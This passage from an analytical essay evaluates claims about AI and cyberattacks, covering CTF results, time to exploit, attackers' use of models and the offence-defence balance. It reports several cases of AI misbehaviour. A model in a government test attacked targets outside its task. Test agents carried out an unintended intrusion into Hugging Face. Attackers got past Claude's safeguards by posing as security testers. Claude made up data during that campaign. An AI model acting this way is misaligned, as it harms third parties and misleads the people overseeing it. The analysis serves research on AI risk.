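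To make it easy for AI teams to take part, the organisers chose only cryptography and reverse engineering tasks, which players could solve on their own computers without contacting another machine. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form. The organisers set the difficulty so that an older Palisade agent would solve about half of the 20 tasks, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. That is a strong result, and AI teams kept pace with the best human teams, but the tasks did not require players to find a way into a network, move between machines or avoid notice.

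Cyber Apocalypse, which Palisade used for its one-hour estimate, started five days later and included much of what the first contest had left out. About two thirds of its tasks required players to interact with an external machine. CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks and came 859th of 8,129 teams. Palisade's agent, built on Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, solved 19 of 20 tasks in the first contest and five of 62 in the second. Palisade blamed its own supporting software, which it had not designed to work with external machines. The drop shows that a ranking in one contest predicts little about the next, but given the software problem, it doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

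The 2026 Report (Bengio et al.) similarly notes that one AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals. The system was Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic published both results itself. A company has little to gain by advertising a score of zero, so the failure is easier to believe than the success. The top 3% finish also means less in a competition at that level.

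The body of the 2026 Report also cites the Palisade paper as evidence that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than whole attacks, which is a fair description of the contest. But the key findings give the ranking without this warning, next to a claim about finding vulnerabilities in real software. The agent had solved 19 puzzles on a local machine, but a minister who reads only the key findings would probably picture one that breaks into computers better than 95% of human hackers.

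### Did AI solve capture the flag?

CAI's makers then entered it in other contests during 2025, and their results suggest that AI was improving at CTF faster than the 2026 Report's examples imply. The table combines their figures with Palisade's.

| Contest in 2025 | Teams | CAI's final place | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 403 | 20th | 19 of 20 tasks |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 859th | 20 of 62 tasks |
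| Dragos OT | over 1,200 | 6th | 32 of 34 flags |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 635 | 21st | 58 tasks |
| Neurogrid | 155 | 1st | 41 of 45 flags |

*Cybersecurity AI* exaggerates when it concludes that well-engineered agents have solved "Jeopardy-style" CTFs, in which players pick separate tasks from a board. CAI's makers wrote the paper, so they have an interest in the claim. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI captured 30 of 77 flags, although it played for only three hours. At the Dragos contest on industrial control systems, it held first place after seven to eight hours and then slipped to sixth. Still, its first place at Neurogrid, with 41 of 45 flags, would have been hard to imagine a year earlier, when 43% on high-school tasks counted as progress.

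In late 2025, even these enthusiasts roughly agreed with the Report that a model could do very well on a prepared task and still fail to handle an opponent who was changing the situation. They argued that the field should switch to "attack and defence" contests, in which teams attack each other's systems while protecting their own. They said such contests test adaptive reasoning and resilience, which they called "uniquely human, for now".

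### After February 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government and provides staff for the Report's secretariat. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, to estimate that the length of software task AI systems complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Models' results on the institute's own cyber tasks were ahead of the earlier trend.

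Doubling every 4.2 months means growing about sevenfold in a year. The 2026 Report's own figures suggest slower growth, with the length of programming tasks that agents could reliably complete rising a little over threefold in a year, from under ten minutes to about half an hour. If the institute's rate is right, the tasks had become roughly four times as long between mid-2025, when the evidence about agents losing track and failing to recover ends, and the Report's publication. Completing longer tasks doesn't guarantee successful attacks, because a long test may have no active defenders. But the Report attributed the lack of autonomous attacks mainly to agents' difficulty with long sequences of actions, and their ability to carry out such sequences was improving fastest.

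The institute's later results are a more direct test of the claim. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes how the institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's newest flagship model in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

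The 29.2% figure measures how often the model attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, so it depends on the model's inclination as well as its ability. A run in which the model stuck to its task counts the same as one in which it tried to attack and failed. The rate could therefore be higher for a user who asked for such an attack. But the targets were simulated, and ordinary customers don't get the model with its filters switched off. The result fits badly with "cannot yet execute them autonomously" but quite well with "cannot reliably".

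By then there had also been a real case, the intrusion of 11–13 July into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents it was running in a test of hacking skills very probably carried out the intrusion, and OpenAI realised this only on 20 July. Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

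The statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack was therefore accurate in February 2026 but is now out of date. The Report's broader claim, that AI systems cannot yet carry out attacks autonomously, no longer holds as written. That claim was about attacks carried out without people steering them, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had done this. People had built the test, given the agents hacking tasks and paid for the computers they ran on, but a criminal would also have to set up the agents and pay for the computers.

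It is still unclear whether AI can do this reliably. We can't infer from one successful incident how many similar attempts would fail. The incident also took several hundred agents, and a group without an AI company's computing budget might not be able to run that many. The institute's 29.2% comes from a simulation. The more careful wording in the body of the 2026 Report is still defensible, though there is now more evidence against it.

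Two of the report's other conclusions hold up better. AI systems are automating more parts of cyberattacks, as the report said, and later results strengthen that conclusion. The report also described collaboration between people and AI as the dominant way of working in cyber operations. The incident doesn't contradict that description, because a single accident inside an AI company doesn't show that criminals have changed how they work.

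The report's warning that controlled tests give only limited insight into real attacks has also proved correct. Its examples mostly suggested that tests overstate what models can do. It cited results on source code that don't carry over to closed systems, and a strong placing in picoCTF followed by no success in PlaidCTF. But tests can also understate what models can do. In July 2026, agents in a test did something to a real company that no published evaluation had shown them doing.

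## The time between disclosure and exploitation

A patch protects those who install it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw, as the clinic example showed. Once the maker of the booking package publishes a patch, a criminal who had never heard of the package can compare the two versions and see that only the new one checks what is inside each file. He still has to write an exploit and find clinics that run the old version. Meanwhile, the clinics have to notice the announcement, test the patch on a copy of the system in case it breaks the bookings, choose a time when the site can go down, and install it.

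Security specialists call the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation the *time to exploit*. A flaw with a published fix is an *n-day*, in contrast to a zero-day. AI could plausibly shorten the time to exploit, because language models can already compare two versions of a program and write an input that reaches the repaired line. CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to trigger known flaws, tests a similar ability.

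The 2025 Report described slow patching but gave no figure for the time to exploit. The First Key Update put it at "days in some cases", and the 2026 Report covered the subject in only one row of a table.

### Heartbleed and old code

The 2025 Report's example of slow patching is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind a large share of websites. An attacker could send a server a short message labelled as much longer, and the server would fill out its reply with whatever was next in its memory, sometimes including passwords. OpenSSL's developers published a fix in April 2014, but according to the Report, systems stayed exposed for weeks because administrators were slow to install it.

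Heartbleed had been in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years before anyone reported it. The Report's main concern was old flaws of this kind. AI tools may eventually catch mistakes in new code before it ships, but much of the software in use is older than the tools, and nobody has searched it with them. Attackers who have good AI could search it with little effort. Defenders would have to find the same flaws, write patches, and get them through testing at places such as hospitals and electricity substations, which the Report said were likely to adopt AI late. The Report called the time until defenders catch up a "critical transition period".

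Heartbleed supports only the part of this argument about slow patching, because it dates from 2014 and involved no AI. The Report cited no evidence that attackers were using AI to find old flaws. In late 2024, it was reasonable to guess that old code held many flaws that AI could find.

The evidence for that guess is much better now. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that advanced models were finding more problems, mostly of well-understood kinds, in code its engineers had already studied closely. The company's own searches accounted for a larger share of that month's fixes than before, and a new scanning system that combines several models found many of those flaws. Larger monthly releases of fixes were becoming normal. Microsoft sells AI products and has a reason to credit AI, but its admission that the flaws were of familiar kinds reflects poorly on its earlier reviews.

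The Report raised the concern that attackers would find old flaws first, but in Microsoft's account a defender did, using source code that most outsiders lack. The danger remains because each discovery leads to a patch, and attackers can then try to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch. In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI could set off a "patch wave", a surge of security fixes within a short time, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026).

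A hospital that can test and install 20 patches a month keeps up as long as its suppliers issue no more than 20. If they issue 30, it is 120 patches behind after a year, or six months' work. Real hospitals would do somewhat better, since one Windows update carries many fixes and staff can postpone the least important patches. But defenders can fall behind because suppliers issue more patches, even if attackers get no faster, and time to exploit measures only attackers' speed.

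### "Shrunk to days"

In October 2025, the First Key Update stated that the time available to deal with a disclosed flaw had shrunk to days in some cases and would probably shrink further as AI advances. It took this claim from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, but changed the claim's meaning.

The Update's sentence begins "As a result" and follows two sentences about AI systems finding and patching flaws, so most readers will conclude that AI has already shortened the window. The NCSC wrote that the window had already shrunk to days and that AI would "almost certainly reduce this further", but it gave no cause for the shrinkage so far. The result that the Update cites just before this claim is from DARPA's final, and DARPA announced it in August 2025, three months after the NCSC's assessment.

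In other respects the Update was more cautious than its source. It replaced the NCSC's "almost certainly" with "likely", a much weaker term on the NCSC's fixed probability scale. "Almost certainly" means 95–100% on that scale, as the Update itself explains a few lines earlier. The Update also added "in some cases", which is sensible, since attackers take months to exploit some flaws and never exploit many others.

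The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. This assessment includes no dataset, gives no figure more exact than "days", and does not say how long the time was before it shrank. The agency may well have good evidence, but nobody outside can check it. The Report's only statement about the length of time between disclosure and exploitation therefore rests on an official judgement rather than a published measurement.

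The forecast is more specific than the Update's summary. The NCSC expects AI tools to make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, which would increase attacks on unpatched systems. It also expects a divide between systems that keep pace with attackers and a large number that don't, because it sees only a remote chance that everyone will have AI for defence by then.

Another of the agency's forecasts looks less accurate. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against that forecast, although it was an accident and the NCSC might not class it as advanced. If the agency was wrong, it underestimated AI, which is no reason to discount its warning about exploitation times.

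### One row of a table

The 2026 Report's section on cyberattacks omits the claim about days. It cites an older NCSC assessment, from January 2024, and covers the speed of exploitation in a table that sorts types of attack by recent trend and AI's probable contribution. The row on "attack development and weaponisation" (turning a flaw into a usable attack) shows an increase. The Report concludes that AI appears to have contributed but is probably secondary to other factors, and that it is unclear whether AI let attackers do anything substantial beyond their own skill level.

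The evidence for the increase is one sentence in Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025. It states that quick weaponisation has increasingly affected the time between a vulnerability's disclosure, the release of a patch and its installation. Microsoft gave no figures there for how long these periods are or how much they have changed. The surrounding passage doesn't mention AI. It describes criminals who use scanning tools to find unpatched systems or copy attacks that other people have publicised, neither of which requires a language model.

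The row quotes two security companies on AI. Check Point reported that criminals increasingly use AI to create and improve malware. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found AI-generated content in a worm that spread through npm, a large collection of shared JavaScript code. Neither quotation is about how soon attackers exploit a published flaw, which is the trend the row describes. The conclusion that AI was secondary is therefore the writers' own judgement, though it was probably right.

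Microsoft also reports that, among the cases its incident response team handled, the share that began with an exploit against a public-facing application fell from 16% to 11% in a year. Elsewhere the same report attributes 18% of breaches to unpatched web assets, without explaining how the two figures fit together. Mandiant (2026), a security company that Google owns, found that exploits were still the most common way attackers got in, among the attacks it investigated in 2025. A rise or fall in the share of intrusions that begin with an exploit is weak evidence about the speed of exploitation. Exploitation can become faster while its share falls, for instance if criminals find it even easier to log in with stolen passwords.

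### What minus seven days means

The best-known measurements come from Google. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days. A negative number means that attackers used the flaw before the software's maker released a patch. Google therefore measures from the patch's release, whereas the Report measures from public disclosure, which often happens on the same day but can come earlier or later.

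Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's averages as 63 days for 2018, minus one day for 2024 and minus seven days for 2025. The values for the years in between come from *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal web page and so a weaker source. It calls all the values medians, but Google calls its latest figure a mean.

| Period | Time to exploit | Change from previous period |
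|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – |
| 2020 | 44 days | −19 |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | −12 |
| 2023 | 5 days | −27 |
| 2024 | −1 day | −6 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | −6 |

The mean time to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If, in a hypothetical set of ten flaws, attackers exploit eight of them ten days after the patch and the other two 75 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, the same as Google's figure. The median is plus ten days, and an organisation that patches within a week is safe from attacks on eight of the ten flaws. Google Cloud interprets its mean as showing that exploitation is "routinely occurring" before a patch exists. That may be true, but a mean can't show it. A median of minus seven days would show that at least half of the flaws were attacked before the patch.

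The figure also covers only exploited flaws, so attackers don't necessarily exploit the typical published flaw a week before its patch. The metrics in *M-Trends 2026* are based on the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Help Net Security attributes the time-to-exploit figure to Google's threat intelligence group, which may draw on more cases. Either way, Google's investigators probably see many of the most capable attackers, who are also the most likely to have zero-days.

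Exploitation in recent years may look faster than it was. If the series groups flaws by the year of the patch, a count that stops at the end of December 2025 would include a flaw exploited before its patch that month, but miss one patched that month and first exploited the following June. Adding such late cases would raise the 2025 figure for time to exploitation.

According to Help Net Security, at least two groups of attackers exploited a zero-day flaw in 2025 in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation, and three more groups exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July. The time from disclosure to the first attack is therefore negative, but that number leaves out the protection that patching still offered. An organisation that installed the patch promptly was safe from the three later groups, provided the earlier ones had not already broken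 in.

Google links the fall below zero to the rising use of zero-days. The number of zero-days rises when attackers find or buy more unknown flaws, and also when investigators get better at noticing them. It does not measure how long criminals take to turn a published patch into an exploit, the subject of the Report's claim about the window after disclosure. A median for n-days alone would be the useful figure, but neither Google's mean nor the blog's series provides it.

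### How much of the fall could AI explain?

AI could shorten the average time between disclosure and exploitation in two ways. It could help attackers write exploits for n-days sooner, or it could help them find more zero-days, which would lower the average even if attackers exploited n-days no faster.

The dates suggest that AI had little to do with most of the fall. Google's average dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024. If the blog's values are right, the average had already fallen to five days in 2023. The Interim Report found in May 2024 that models could break into a highly insecure website, which is much easier than writing exploits for the products that espionage groups attack. At the end of 2024, the 2025 Report still considered traditional methods dominant in finding flaws and AI's success at hacking systems low to moderate.

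Only the last six days of the reduction in time to exploitation came in 2025, when AI models were better, and that part of the reduction is the most closely tied to zero-days. AI may have helped attackers find some of those zero-days, but neither Google's account nor Microsoft's shows that it did. The 2026 Report's word "secondary" fairly describes AI's role up to 2025, though it may overstate that role for most of the period.

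What happens after a flaw is disclosed depends partly on how quickly organisations patch it. The security company Edgescan puts the time to repair serious web application flaws at roughly 48 to 76 days, with little change over the years. xm4ch1ne cites these figures and concludes that attackers have been ahead since about 2020. The comparison is loose, because the repair times cover serious flaws in general and the exploitation times cover only flaws that somebody attacked.

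Even so, the figures suggest that a further fall in the time to exploitation would hurt some organisations much more than others. An organisation that takes 60 days to install a patch is exposed for 55 days if attacks begin on the fifth day, and for 59 if AI brings them forward to the first. For one that patches in seven days, the same change triples the exposure from two days to six. Faster exploitation therefore mainly reduces the advantage of patching quickly. Slow organisations already leave attackers plenty of time, and the greater danger for them is that more people will be able to attack, causing the increase in volume that the NCSC expects AI to bring by 2027.

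## Use by real attackers

Researchers can test whether AI is able to attack computers, but their evidence that criminals and spies use it comes mostly from *threat intelligence*, the work of companies and agencies that track hackers and publish some of what they find. The cyber passage of the Interim Report, published in May 2024, named no attackers who used AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, found "strong evidence" that both criminal and state groups did, but it did not conclude that AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks.

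### From "reportedly" to "strong evidence"

The Interim Report came closest to evidence of real-world use in a separate section on scams. It reported that "novel social engineering attacks", which trick people instead of machines, rose by 135% between January and February 2023 in a sample of email accounts. It noted that people thought this rise corresponded to the spread of ChatGPT, which had been public for about two months. The timing suggests a link, but the figure doesn't show that a model wrote any of the messages.

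The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described attackers as "beginning to use" AI and the risks as "growing but currently limited". State-sponsored groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, analyse published vulnerabilities, research satellite communication protocols, fix errors in scripts and look for ways to hide malware.

Those findings came from an announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the Interim Report. The companies said OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft tracked the groups, and OpenAI could see what they had typed into its models. The companies published a summary of each group's requests. Outsiders could compare the groups with those that other security companies follow, but they couldn't read the prompts or confirm who owned an account.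 Most of the listed uses resemble how programmers and translators ordinarily use chatbots, which fits the word "limited".

The First Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, used firmer language in October 2025. It stated that, according to AI companies, state-linked and criminal groups "are actively using" models. The examples had barely changed since January: translating, analysing disclosed vulnerabilities, evading detection, and writing code for hacking tools. But the Update now cited three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included criminals as well as states.

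Some of the cases behind that sentence were more serious than its examples suggest. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* covered an extortion campaign in which the attacker worked with Claude Code and used AI to set ransom demands of more than $500,000. Another group used Claude in a nine-month campaign against targets in Vietnam. *FragBench* (2026), a study of attacks that hackers split into harmless-looking requests, includes both cases in a list of incidents graded by the kind of evidence that AI took part.

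Both of these cases are graded "directly observed", the top grade. Other entries are "vendor-inferred". Microsoft, for instance, inferred in March 2026 that a North Korean group was using AI tools to develop malware. Direct observation is much better evidence that somebody used AI, because the AI company has the conversation in its own records. But a case can get this grade without anyone outside that company confirming it.

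Europol, the EU's police agency, was the Update's only public source on criminals' use of AI. It reported a rise, on both the ordinary web and the dark web, in malicious language models, which answer requests that commercial chatbots would refuse. It concluded that these models lower the barrier to entry for offenders. Anyone with access to the markets can check that the models are on offer, but an advert doesn't show that a model works or that a buyer has used it in an attack. Europol's assessment dates from 2024, so it can't show a change during 2025.

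Malicious models are fairly easy to produce. The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, mentions attackers' use of AI only to note that people have adapted numerous downloadable models to do harmful tasks or ignore their safeguards. AI companies don't see what happens on a model that runs on a criminal's own computer, so their reports probably miss some of the use by attackers who take the most care to hide.

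The 2026 Report dropped the attribution to companies from its key findings and stated that there is "strong evidence" of active use, though the evidence still came largely from companies. In explaining what had changed since January 2025, the report cited five documents on attackers' use, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic and one from Google. It also cited Anthropic and Google for its statement that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

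The evidence for the narrow claim that attackers use AI can fairly be called "strong". Three competing companies each found such use among their own customers, and the claim doesn't depend on whether AI made the attacks any better. The evidence that use has grown is weaker. The International AI Safety Report notes that developers "now frequently report" attempts at misuse, but they would also report more if they had started to look harder.

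### Malware that calls an AI model

The most technically novel case in the 2026 Report came from Google's threat intelligence team, which in November 2025 described malware that contacts an AI service while running and requests new code. Antivirus programs recognise much malware by patterns in its code, so an antivirus company could learn an ordinary program's pattern and block it everywhere. A program that uses a model to rewrite parts of itself can have a different pattern each time.

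The International AI Safety Report called this malware experimental and fragile because it depends on somebody else's AI service, and the provider can cut it off by suspending the attacker's account. An attacker could avoid this by building a model into the malware, but current models are too large.

A third way, which the writers don't discuss, is to use the victim's own AI tools. *FragBench* lists a program called QUIETVAULT, from Google's reporting of the same month, which did this with the victim's AI command-line tool. Suspending the attacker's account would not stop such a program, because it uses the victim's account. The method works only on machines with an AI tool installed, but many programmers have one, and their computers often hold passwords to other systems.

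This evidence is easier to check than a summary of someone's chats because a researcher with a copy of the malware can run it on an isolated machine and watch what it sends to the AI service. That would confirm how the malware works, but not how many victims it had or whether the AI part made any difference to them.

### The intrusion that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the activity with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, the group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical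 manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the attacks succeeded.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by falsely telling it that it was working for a security firm and testing a client's defences. A real tester might send the same request, so a model that refused it would also refuse honest customers.

They had also built software around Claude that divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, testing passwords, moving between machines and extracting data. Claude carried out specific technical actions on human operators' instructions, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. The software kept track of the state of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from separate sessions.

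Models tend to lose track of the state of a long attack, so the attackers used conventional software to track it. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do alone, but better evidence that attackers can use models that can't carry out a whole attack by themselves.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. The 2026 Report refers to the "effort involved in an intrusion", Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* to intrusion activities, and Paul, Weiss to the operation as a whole. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 commands, and a person makes ten decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. Measured by actions, the attack is about 99% automated, but a conventional scanning tool that sends thousands of requests by itself would also score highly. If Anthropic's figure measures hours, people did 10 to 20 hours of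 work in a campaign that would otherwise have taken them 100. This would matter far more to a defender, because the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. Outsiders cannot calculate either figure without Anthropic's records.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. This is easy to believe because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product. It also weakens the case for the higher estimates of autonomy, because someone had to check which results were real.

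#### What outsiders could check

Investigators who report an intrusion normally publish *indicators of compromise*, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other defenders recognise the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic's report had none. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called the techniques "off-the-shelf things" and criticised the report for leaving little room for outside validation. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no hint of how it had attributed the attack to China. Heise quotes a third critic, Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt".

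The complaint about off-the-shelf techniques is mostly beside the point, because Anthropic's central claim was about how much of the work AI did. Cheap automation of ordinary techniques is also the most likely way for AI to increase the number of attacks. The doubts about autonomy are stronger, and Anthropic's own description of the operators and the surrounding software supports them. Because the indicators are missing, the public has only Anthropic's word for the attribution, the targets and the percentage, though their absence doesn't show that Anthropic invented anything. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. A few outsiders may therefore have been able to check parts of the account.

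The 2026 Report treats the case unevenly. Its body attributes the 80–90% figure to "one AI developer", but its key findings state without attribution that at least one real incident involved semi-autonomous capabilities. The cyber section mentions neither the criticism, which had been public for more than two months, nor the data Claude invented.

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further, claiming that the campaign "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". It also notes that a committee of the US House of Representatives summoned Anthropic's chief executive to testify. The summons shows how seriously politicians took the report, but it is not evidence that the report was accurate.

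### How the writers graded AI's contribution

A table in the 2026 Report is meant to separate the growth of an attack type from AI's part in that growth. For each of four types, it gives the trend between 2024 and 2025, the evidence that attackers use AI or could benefit from it, and a judgement on whether AI contributed to the trend.

| | Phishing and deepfakes | Data and credential theft |
|---|---|---|
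| Trend | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025; "sharp increase" in phishing in 2024 | Credential theft attempts up 23%; ransomware and other destructive attacks up 87%; data taken by ten ransomware families up 92.7% |
| Evidence on AI | "Confirmed use" in real operations | "Indications" that AI can help attackers |
| AI's part in the trend | "Very likely" contributed | "Limited" and probably secondary |

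Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The report gives two reasons for calling the use of AI in phishing "very likely": the task is clearly within AI's abilities, and several sources report that multiple attackers use AI for it. Both reasons are sound. Language models are good at writing fluent, personal messages, and phishing doesn't require a software flaw or a long sequence of steps. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers increasingly used generative AI throughout 2024, especially for social engineering, and Fortinet described fraudsters who use AI-generated video to get past identity checks.

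The trend itself is less well measured. The 32% rise is Microsoft's figure for identity-based attacks, a category that includes guessing passwords in bulk, which takes no AI. Microsoft wrote only that the rise "may reflect" attackers' increasing use of AI, which is considerably less confident than the writers' "very likely".

Credentials are passwords and other login details. The figures in this row are mostly larger, but the evidence on AI consists of three separate cases. One criminal relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Google found the malware that changes its behaviour by calling a model. A ransomware group, APT INC, used a data-destroying script that a language model had probably written. At least one of these was a real operation, but the grade is lower because the sources describe few attackers using AI this way, whereas they report widespread adoption for phishing. Criminals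 also already had ready-made tools for stealing passwords and locking files before language models existed. However, according to the report, some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

The two grades are hard to compare because they measure different things. "Very likely" is the probability that AI contributed at all, and "limited" describes how much it contributed. Even if AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, it could account for only a twentieth of it. A policymaker who reads the table as a ranking would conclude that AI caused most of the rise in phishing, but the text makes no such claim.

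The other two rows cover influence operations, such as covert propaganda, where AI "likely" contributed, and the weaponisation of vulnerabilities, where its role was probably secondary. Phishing received the highest grade, but according to a note under the table, it is outside the scope of the cyber section and appears only for comparison. For the two kinds of technical attack within the section's scope, the table lists AI as secondary to other factors.

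### Scale and severity

The first key finding on cyberattacks cites "strong evidence" that attackers use AI. It does not conclude that AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causal effects are difficult to establish.

Nobody counts attacks directly. Companies count the attacks they notice, and the International AI Safety Report warns that a rise in these counts may come from better detection. If the number of attacks stays the same but a security company's tools catch 66% of them instead of the previous year's 50%, the company's total rises by 32%.

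A record of AI use also doesn't show what would have happened without it. A group that used Claude to write a script might otherwise have written the same script an hour later, copied one from the internet, or given up. If a group's attacks became rarer or cruder after an AI company banned it, that would suggest that AI had been helping. But the group could switch to another company's model or to a downloaded one, and the company that banned it would no longer see what it was doing.

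The 2026 Report's key finding called it uncertain whether AI had increased the scale of attacks, but its body stated that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and that only its exact effect on frequency was unknown. These claims seem inconsistent. The second may refer to AI speeding up particular attacks while its effect on the total remained unclear, which the evidence would support. The Report also concluded that AI had so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger rather than creating new ones, citing Google and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

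Companies have continued to publish reports on attackers' use of AI since February 2026. In September Anthropic published *Countering misuse of AI*, which the malware catalogue Malpedia tags with 37 numbered groups. This adds to the evidence that many different groups use AI, but the count depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched, and the tags don't show which groups broke into computers or how much damage they did.

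## Attackers, defenders and access to models

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so evidence that criminals use AI doesn't show that they are gaining an advantage over their victims. Security researchers use the term *offence-defence balance* for the question of which side a technology helps more. All four publications that assess cyberattacks left this question open, but their reasons changed each time.

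In May 2024 the Interim Report found little evidence that AI favoured either attackers or defenders. It argued that attackers would not inevitably succeed, because AI could also cut the time people spend finding and fixing flaws. But installing patches everywhere takes time, and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. The report said the outcome would probably depend partly on how much money and expertise each organisation had. It also warned that programmers who rely on AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws without noticing. The First Key Update repeated this warning, citing the German and French cybersecurity agencies.

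### The two conditions of January 2025

The 2025 Report made a more definite forecast that AI was likely to tip the balance towards attackers "only under specific conditions", and it named two. Either AI automates the tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defences, or attackers get the best AI while some defenders do not have it.

Their main example of a task without a matching defence was hardware tampering. An attacker who alters a chip decides how well to hide the change, while the defender has to search without knowing where it is or what it looks like. The change may create a *hardware backdoor*, which lets somebody get around a device's security. The asymmetry is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The writers cited Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities, to show that such attacks can do physical damage. But Stuxnet was a program that changed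 how machines ran, not an alteration to a chip, and it is more than a decade older than today's language models. The writers acknowledged that there was no public evidence of anyone using AI to automate such threats in working systems, and noted that AI could also help designers find weaknesses in a chip before anyone makes it.

The first condition has looked less likely to hold in ordinary software since the AI Cyber Challenge, where automated systems repaired most of the flaws they found. But organisations still have to test and install the repairs.

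The January 2025 International AI Safety Report illustrated unequal access with small and medium-sized firms, which might not be able to afford defences that use AI. Hospitals might adopt such defences late because they have few security staff and networks full of old, mismatched equipment. Operators of electricity substations often have to meet strict criteria before they install anything new. Attackers have no such constraints. If these examples are right, the second condition already held for many hospitals and substations at the time. By the report's reasoning, AI was likely to favour attackers against those targets, even if the overall balance was unclear.

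*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), which the 2026 Report cites, argues that the idea of a balance between attack and defence doesn't describe such organisations well. This idea assumes that defenders bear the cost of a breach and can invest in better protection soon enough. In the paper's view, neither is true of a large share of companies. It describes these "trailing-edge organizations" as spending very little on security now and probably being unprepared when attackers use AI to find more flaws faster.

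Suppose breaking into a clinic costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and earns him $2,000, so he doesn't bother. Then AI that everyone can buy makes both attack and defence ten times cheaper. Neither of the 2025 Report's conditions holds, but the attack now costs $500 and is worth doing. The clinic's defences are cheaper too, but this only helps if the clinic buys them, and it has never had an intruder. The attacker gains until the clinic reacts. The word "only" in the 2025 forecast was therefore too strong, because the two conditions leave out whether defenders use the tools available to them.

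### One flaw against many steps

The First Key Update, published in October 2025, argues that an attacker may need only one serious flaw, whereas a defender has to find and fix all of them to guarantee security. Its counterargument is that an attacker usually has to take several steps after getting in, and the defender can detect the attack at each one.

The Update cites *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), which lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn asked how AI might change each argument and concluded that it would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, and that cyber conflict was "too multifaceted for a single answer". This supports the Update's decision to leave the question open, though the two arguments the Update gives are a small sample of the debate.

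Invented numbers make the two arguments easier to compare. If the defender has a 10% chance of detecting the attacker at each of ten steps, the attacker gets through all ten about 35% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for an unreliable AI system. If a system has 100 flaws and the defender has a 99% chance of finding and fixing each one, no flaws remain about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Both figures assume that the outcome for each step or flaw is independent of the others.

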